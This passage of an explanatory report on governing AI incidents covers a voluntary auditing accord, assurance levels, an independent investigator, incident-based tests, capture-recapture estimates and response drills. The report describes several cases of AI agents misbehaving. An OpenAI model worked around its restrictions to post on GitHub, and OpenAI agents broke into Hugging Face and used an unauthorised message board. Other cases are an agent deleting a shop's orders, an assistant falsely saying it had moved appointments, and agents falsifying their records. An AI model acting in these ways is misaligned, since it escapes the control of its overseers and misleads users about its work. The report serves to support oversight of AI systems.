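The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the six signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI, met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they agreed that each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the January date, according to the White House statement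 quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Oddly, the companies can hire their auditors a month before they have to write the standards that the auditors will apply. An auditor could use the month to plan, and might improve the standards by asking how anyone would test them. However, the standards are internal, so two companies could both pass while meeting very different requirements. The auditors also have no deadline, so the board committees may meet before the auditors have found anything.

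The four layers and the December dates leave most of the five questions open. The companies hire the auditors, as the plants did in Gujarat before the reform, and presumably pay them. Nothing defines "independent", so an auditor that also sells the company consulting services or owns its shares might still qualify. There is no minimum level of access for auditors and no duty to publish their findings, even in summary.

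The meaning of "auditor" is also unclear. The accord allows an evaluator instead, and METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has said in the past that it does not claim to audit anyone. A company might meet the accord's wording by hiring a firm to run hacking tests, without anyone giving an opinion on whether its controls work.

A company that misses a date or ignores its auditor faces no penalty under the accord. A company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit might face a case under ordinary consumer protection law, but one that quietly did nothing would risk only embarrassment. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Mascellino reports that the signatories promised to meet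 regularly to set standards, and that the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law.

### Standards and levels of assurance

Financial auditors give two levels of assurance. Limited assurance means the auditor found nothing to suggest that the company's claim is wrong, while reasonable assurance means the auditor did enough work to state that the claim is right in all important respects. An AI company could truthfully announce that it had "passed an external audit" in either case, and few readers would know how much checking the auditor had done.

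The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of AI companies, has proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026). At the lowest level, an auditor examines a system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

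Their scale measures how much confidence a reader can place in the result, whereas the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose measure what an evaluator may use. If a company gave an auditor full use of a model's internals but hand-picked the incident records, the auditor could still provide only weak assurance about how the company handles incidents. The breach investigators were in a similar position at first, when OpenAI had selected their transcripts. They could vouch for most of the relevant activity only after OpenAI gave them a nearly complete set and the means to check it.

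Common levels would make the accord's third layer much easier to interpret, because a company would have to state which level its auditor had reached. The main objection is that nobody yet knows which practices make a frontier model safe, so an early standard might reward paperwork. That is a good reason to postpone certifying models as safe, but a weaker reason to postpone audits of a company's records and release decisions, which an auditor can already check.

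### An investigator for AI incidents

An audit happens on a schedule, so it may come months before or after something goes wrong. Several groups therefore want a separate body, or at least a separate process, for investigating serious incidents.

METR's proposal is the least demanding for companies. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers or at least with their review. Fox-Sowell reports in *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* that the Aspen Institute, a US think tank, has drawn up a process for state governments to follow when AI produces dangerous results. Arnold and Llerena went further in The Guardian after METR and Redwood published their findings, calling for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies,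 as Common Dreams reported. At a panel discussion covered by LawAI, Arnold said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting, backed by the power to investigate.

The usual model for independent outside evaluation is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents and is independent of both the airlines and the aviation regulator. Congress funds it, and its investigators decide what to examine, can subpoena records and publish their own conclusions. They don't need an airline's permission to start or continue an investigation. Companies have somewhat less reason to hide things from the NTSB because it can't fine anyone and US law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, though lawyers can still use the underlying facts.

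With these powers, an investigator could have asked OpenAI for everything its staff wrote about the observation in late May. The investigator could also have interviewed the people who let the evaluation continue on June 27, which METR and Redwood had no mandate to do.

Speed and expertise are the main difficulties. The METR and Redwood team started work eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role and published within another four weeks. The NTSB often takes more than a year to finish a report, by which time an AI company may have replaced the model several times. But the NTSB usually publishes a preliminary account of the facts within about 30 days, and an investigator of AI incidents could do the same.

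A new agency would also struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, since AI companies pay far more. The NTSB handles a similar shortage by letting manufacturers and airlines contribute technical experts, but it excludes their lawyers and writes the conclusions itself. An AI agency would probably depend even more on the company's staff, because only they may know how the model was trained or where the logs are. But the agency could compel them to answer, and it wouldn't need the company's goodwill to investigate the next incident.

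Lawmakers would still have to decide which incidents the agency could investigate. If it could act only on events that met California's definition of a critical safety incident, it might not have been able to investigate the Hugging Face breach. It would need authority to investigate near misses and breaches that hurt nobody.

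## How the three sources combine and what they still miss

Even an investigator who can demand records depends on what somebody noticed and wrote down. Staff, users and outside evaluators notice different things, so together they can find more than any of them alone, if each finding reaches the people who can use it.

For example, a parent complains that a chatbot recommended ten times the safe dose of fever medicine. Staff log the complaint as a flaw and turn it into a test that every later model has to pass. An outside evaluator reads the log, reruns the test and finds that the model still makes the mistake in Portuguese. The company adds that finding to the log and assigns someone to fix the problem by a deadline.

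Some of these steps have public examples, though none of the examples is complete.

| Step | Closest public example | What remains private |
|---|---|---|
| A user's report becomes a log entry | Anthropic matched complaints about Opus 3 to a bug it had already found in another model | How many complaints developers log as incidents |
| An incident becomes a test | OpenAI wrote tests based on an internal model's misbehaviour | The tests and the scores |
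| An evaluator checks old fixes against the log | METR reviewed a revised risk report by Anthropic | Any outside check of closed incidents |
| An evaluator's finding gets an owner and a deadline | OpenAI listed the recommendations on gpt-oss that it had adopted | The owners, the deadlines and evidence that the changes worked |

Companies may do more than this. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies responses to AI incidents using news reports, notes that companies usually record engineering fixes, retraining and monitoring changes in unpublished documents.

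### Turning an incident into a test

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the fullest public account of this step. It concerns an unreleased model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model exceeded its limits in ways OpenAI's existing tests had not covered. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the public instructions for the task were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results on GitHub.

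OpenAI paused access, wrote tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that examines a whole session instead of one action at a time. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI says that better results on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but it gives no figures.

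OpenAI published this account on July 20, nine days after its agents broke into Hugging Face during evaluations that ran without its chain-of-thought monitors. A new safeguard protects only the models and workloads the company applies it to, so the log entry for each fix should list where it is and isn't in place.

A replay may also fail to reproduce the problem. OpenAI notes that the model's behaviour varies from run to run and that its engineers can't reconstruct the original environment perfectly. A company should first replay the incident with the old model and safeguards to see how often the failure recurs. If it recurs in 10% of replays, a new model that is no better would still have a 12% chance of passing 20 replays in a row, and about a 0.5% chance of passing 50.

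Replaying an agent's session on live systems could repeat the damage, so a test needs a safe copy of the agent's environment. When OpenAI replays coding sessions, a second language model imitates the tools. OpenAI gives that model the code as it stood at the time, a store of earlier tool calls and responses, and read-only connections to other sources. With this help, the simulated sessions passed as real in 49.5% of comparisons, up from 11.6%. A rate of 50% would mean they were indistinguishable from real sessions.

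Results depend on the setup here as much as in other evaluations. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and control code. A company that tested the model only with those instructions and code would get a reassuring score for a different setup from the one that failed.

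Developers may also train a model on the test itself. A pass may then show only that the model has learned that case. In the dosing example, the company could train on some medicines and languages and keep others for testing.

A large set of tests can still miss most of what happens in practice. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed incidents, compared its records with a benchmark of 1,054 test cases. The cases covered only three of the 12 "surfaces" into which the registry sorts incidents. Every case involved an attacker planting instructions for the agent to read, so none resembled the incident in which an agent deleted the online shop's orders with no attacker involved.

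### Checking whether old fixes still work

A fix can stop working when the company releases a new model or changes the code around it. No developer is publicly known to have given an outside evaluator its full incident log and asked whether past fixes still worked.

METR (2026) came closest when it reviewed the section on AI automating research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic changed the report, and METR published an updated review with an appendix explaining the differences. But METR was reconsidering an argument, not testing a fix. Separately, METR reports that one of its staff members spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

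Repeated assessments would make such checks easier. METR gave each of four companies a private report after studying rogue deployments there, and it tentatively plans a similar exercise in late 2026. METR could begin that exercise by asking each company what it had done about the weaknesses in its first report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to ask whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes of an incident.

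An evaluator could do a basic check of whether a company's fixes still work without spending much time. Suppose the company has closed 200 incidents in the past year. The evaluator picks 20 at random and runs the tests for those incidents on the current model, and three fail. The best estimate is that 15% of the fixes no longer work, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 38%. That is imprecise, but a board would learn more from it than from a statement that staff had closed all 200. The evaluator has to choose the sample, because the company would be tempted to offer its most successful fixes.

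Outside evaluators generally can't see users' conversations, so a company can give them a version of the test with invented details. The evaluators can then check whether the fix works, but not whether staff understood the original complaint.

The evaluator's findings should go into the same log as everything else. If the company disputes a finding, it should record its reasons and who accepted the risk. The evaluator should confirm any fix where possible.

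### Estimating how many incidents nobody recorded

A company can use two sources of incident reports to estimate how many incidents occurred in total. The method, known as capture-recapture, is one ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later take a second catch. If 30% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about 30% of the fish in the lake. For incidents, the two sources of reports take the place of the two catches.

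Suppose that internal monitoring finds 60 incidents in three months, users report 40, and 12 appear in both sets. Monitoring therefore found 12 of the 40 incidents that users reported, or 30%. If it found the same share of all incidents, the total is

60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200.

The company has seen 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12) and missed about 112. Monitoring found 30% of the estimated total of 200, users found 20%, and the two together found 44%.

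An overlap of only 12 makes the estimate rough. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which compared two sources of reports on the disease, used a version called Chapman's formula that corrects for small samples. Here it gives

(61 × 41) ÷ 13 − 1 ≈ 191,

with a 95% confidence interval of about 118 to 265. The number of missed incidents could be anywhere from 30 to 177, even if all the method's assumptions hold.

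Software engineers have used capture-recapture to decide when to stop inspecting a document for defects. If the inspectors mostly find the same defects, few probably remain. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates, so a company with only two sources should be cautious about such estimates.

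Researchers have also tested the method on documents with a known number of defects. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on mathematical software that reviews this history, describes experiments in which Briand and colleagues asked professionals to inspect four documents containing 15 to 29 defects each. An AI company could run the same kind of trial with planted incidents.

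In medicine, capture-recapture can show how much a reporting system misses. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* estimated the number of kidney injuries caused by medicines in a group of French patients. Close study of the patients identified 75% of that estimated total, while the national reporting database contained 6.1%.

### Why the estimate is often too low

The calculation assumes that an incident's chance of appearing in one source doesn't depend on whether it appears in the other. This assumption is unlikely to hold if some incidents are much more obvious than others. A deleted database triggers an alert and makes the customer complain, while a small error in a long report may do neither.

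The next table shows how this could produce the same counts of 60, 40 and 12 from a true total of 300.

| Type of incident | True number | Found by monitoring | Reported by users | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 30 | 15 | 9 |
| Subtle | 250 | 30 | 25 | 3 |
| All | 300 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

Monitoring finds 60% of the obvious incidents and 12% of the subtle ones, while users report 30% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Most of the incidents that both sources catch are obvious, so the overlap makes both look more thorough than they are. The formula still estimates 200 incidents in total, which implies that the company missed 112, but it actually missed 212.

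Calculating each type separately would correct the error in this example, because 30 × 15 ÷ 9 = 50 and 30 × 25 ÷ 3 = 250. In practice, staff would have to decide which incidents were obvious before seeing who had found them. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method for software bugs that vary in how easy they are to find. These versions can reduce the problem, but they need either repeated samples or more than two sources.

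Sources can also depend on each other directly. If a complaint leads an engineer to find the session in the logs, the company should credit the incident to users alone. Crediting monitoring too would inflate the overlap and lower the estimate. Public data has a similar weakness. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) says that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same news sources. Both could therefore contain nearly the same incidents and still miss most of what happened.

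Other errors raise the estimate. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, another French study, lists correct matching as one of the method's conditions. If staff failed to match three of the 12 shared incidents, the overlap would fall to nine and the estimate would rise to 267.

The estimate can also be much too high when the sources tend to catch different kinds of incident. *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice* (Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues, 2008) compared five ways of finding harm to patients, including doctors' reports, a patient survey and a review of medical records. The methods found 68 events in total, and no event was found by more than one method. The simple formula would then divide by zero. If the AI company's two sources had no incidents in common, Chapman's formula would give 2,500, which would mostly reflect the difference between what monitors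 and users can see.

A third source helps. *Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in Tuscany Region, Italy, 2016–2017* used three sources and a statistical model that allowed for dependence between pairs of them. Outside evaluators are an awkward third source for an AI company, because they provoke failures in tests rather than observe the ones customers experience. The company could instead search stored sessions for triggers. Or it could estimate the number of flaws instead of incidents, which would let it include evaluators' findings.

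No version of the method reveals events that none of the sources can detect. If there were another 1,000 incidents in which an agent falsified its records and the user believed the work was fine, the counts would still be 60, 40 and 12, and the estimate would still be 200. To find these incidents, the company would need a different kind of evidence, such as independent records from the systems the agent used.

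### Planted reports and response drills

A company can also test whether its staff act on the signals they receive. Someone outside the response team could submit realistic reports of invented failures, some in the week before a launch, and track what happens to each.

Suppose the company plants 20 reports of serious failures. Staff log 16 of them, give 12 the right severity level, and bring seven to someone who can restrict the model within a day. The most useful result is the seven, because a report that stops earlier changes nothing. Losses build up even when each step works fairly well. If staff notice, record, understand, escalate and act on reports correctly 90% of the time at each step, only

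0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

get all the way through.

The person running the test has to keep a private list of the planted reports so that the company doesn't count them as real incidents or report them to a government. That person should also be available to stop the exercise before anyone shuts down a real product.

Planted reports mostly test the early steps, and a response drill tests the later ones. In a drill, the company might announce on a Saturday night that an internal agent has obtained a customer's passwords. Staff would have to find out who can stop the agent, contact the customer and list every place where the same model is running, a step that held up OpenAI's shutdown in July. The drill should also include a restart, with somebody arguing for it.

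Drills with governments may be harder to arrange. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Measuring the time to a decision

Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping the average time to detection short, but a company that measures only detection time can miss a longer delay afterwards. OpenAI's agents left their first message on the unauthorised message board on May 12, and a team noticed such activity about two weeks later. Roughly another 40 days passed before responders shut down the service on July 5.

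The better measure is the time from the first signal to a decision by someone with the authority to stop the activity. A decision to continue counts if that person records the reasons. Investigators should set the starting time afterwards, using the earliest signal they can find, because counting from when somebody opens a ticket leaves out any time the signal sat unread before then. The company should also report its slowest cases, since an average can obscure a few serious delays.

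Corrective actions need a similarly strict count. Suppose 30 were due this quarter, staff marked 24 as complete, and someone other than the owner confirmed that 15 worked. A manager could truthfully report 80% completion, but the company has verified only 50%. Overdue and abandoned actions have to stay in the total, or the company could improve the percentage by dropping the difficult ones.

### When a rising count means better detection

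A log can grow simply because staff record a larger share of events, and the number they find depends heavily on how they look. *Incidence, causes, and consequences of preventable adverse drug reactions occurring in inpatients* combined 32 studies of preventable harm from medicines in hospitals, with measured rates from 0.006 to 13.3 cases per 100 patients. Differences in definition explain some of that range, but studies that relied only on voluntary or prompted reports found significantly lower rates than studies that used other methods.

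Planting test incidents can help an AI company tell whether a rise in logged incidents reflects more incidents or better detection. Suppose its log grows from 88 incidents in one quarter to 130 in the next, while the share of planted incidents that staff and users catch rises from 44% to 65%. Dividing each count by its catch rate gives an estimated 200 incidents in both quarters, so better detection would explain the whole increase. This method works only if the planted incidents resemble real ones. As a further check, the company could review a random sample of sessions the same way each quarter.

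Growth in use can also raise the incident count. Chen and colleagues found that Microsoft's generative AI incidents increased nearly tenfold after the release of GPT-4, which they attribute to millions of new users. Incidents per million sessions would be a more informative measure, though an agent may now take far more actions per session than it did a year ago.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because published counts depend on how much each company discloses, as *The Agent Incident Registry* warns.

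### A minimum version for a small company

A company of 12 people might sell a booking assistant to dental clinics. It uses another developer's model and adds its own instructions and tools to let the assistant move appointments and message patients. The company can't retrain the model or see the developer's monitors. But it knows what the assistant did at each clinic, which the developer may never learn. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an incident are often scattered among several organisations in this way.

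A company this size doesn't need a safety department. It could manage with the following:

- One person looks after a shared incident log, and a deputy covers holidays.
- Clinics and patients can report problems by email or phone, even if they have no account.
- The company keeps its own record of model versions, instructions, tool calls and results for a fixed period, with access limited to the staff who need it.
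- Either person can switch off the assistant's tools immediately, and they practise doing so every three months.
- Staff read 50 random sessions a month and rerun tests from past incidents whenever the model or the company's own code changes.
- Once a year, someone from outside the company picks five closed incidents and checks the fixes.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies deploying agents, and not only the developers, retain information that incident investigators can request. A deploying company's own records matter because the developer may delete logs after 30 days or store none.

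The company then has to decide which problems to send to the developer. Suppose the assistant sometimes tells patients that it has moved an appointment when it hasn't. In a copy of the booking system, this happens in eight of 50 attempts. Staff remove the company's own instructions and repeat the test. If the failure disappears, the instructions are probably the cause and the company can rewrite them. If it still happens about as often, the model may well be the cause, and the developer's other customers could have the same problem.

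Some events should go to the developer at once, before anyone has found the cause. These include serious harm, an agent getting around its permissions or hiding what it did, and any sign that other customers are in danger. Once the New York and Illinois rules take effect, a customer's early report could also give a frontier developer the facts that start its 72-hour legal deadline.

The report should contain:

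- the exact model version, the time of each failure and any request numbers the developer supplied
- the company's instructions to the model, the user's prompts and the tools and permissions involved
- the tool calls and their results, with patients' details replaced
- the number of attempts and failures
- the harm so far, with facts marked as known, estimated or unknown
- any changes the company has already made, and a person to contact

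Developers don't always explain how they would use such information. Of the 11 whose policies Sidhu and colleagues reviewed, only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly described ways to trace problems in products that other companies build. The dental company should ask for a reference number and set a date to follow up. If the developer hasn't replied by then, the company can still stop the assistant from moving appointments and have the clinics' receptionists do it.
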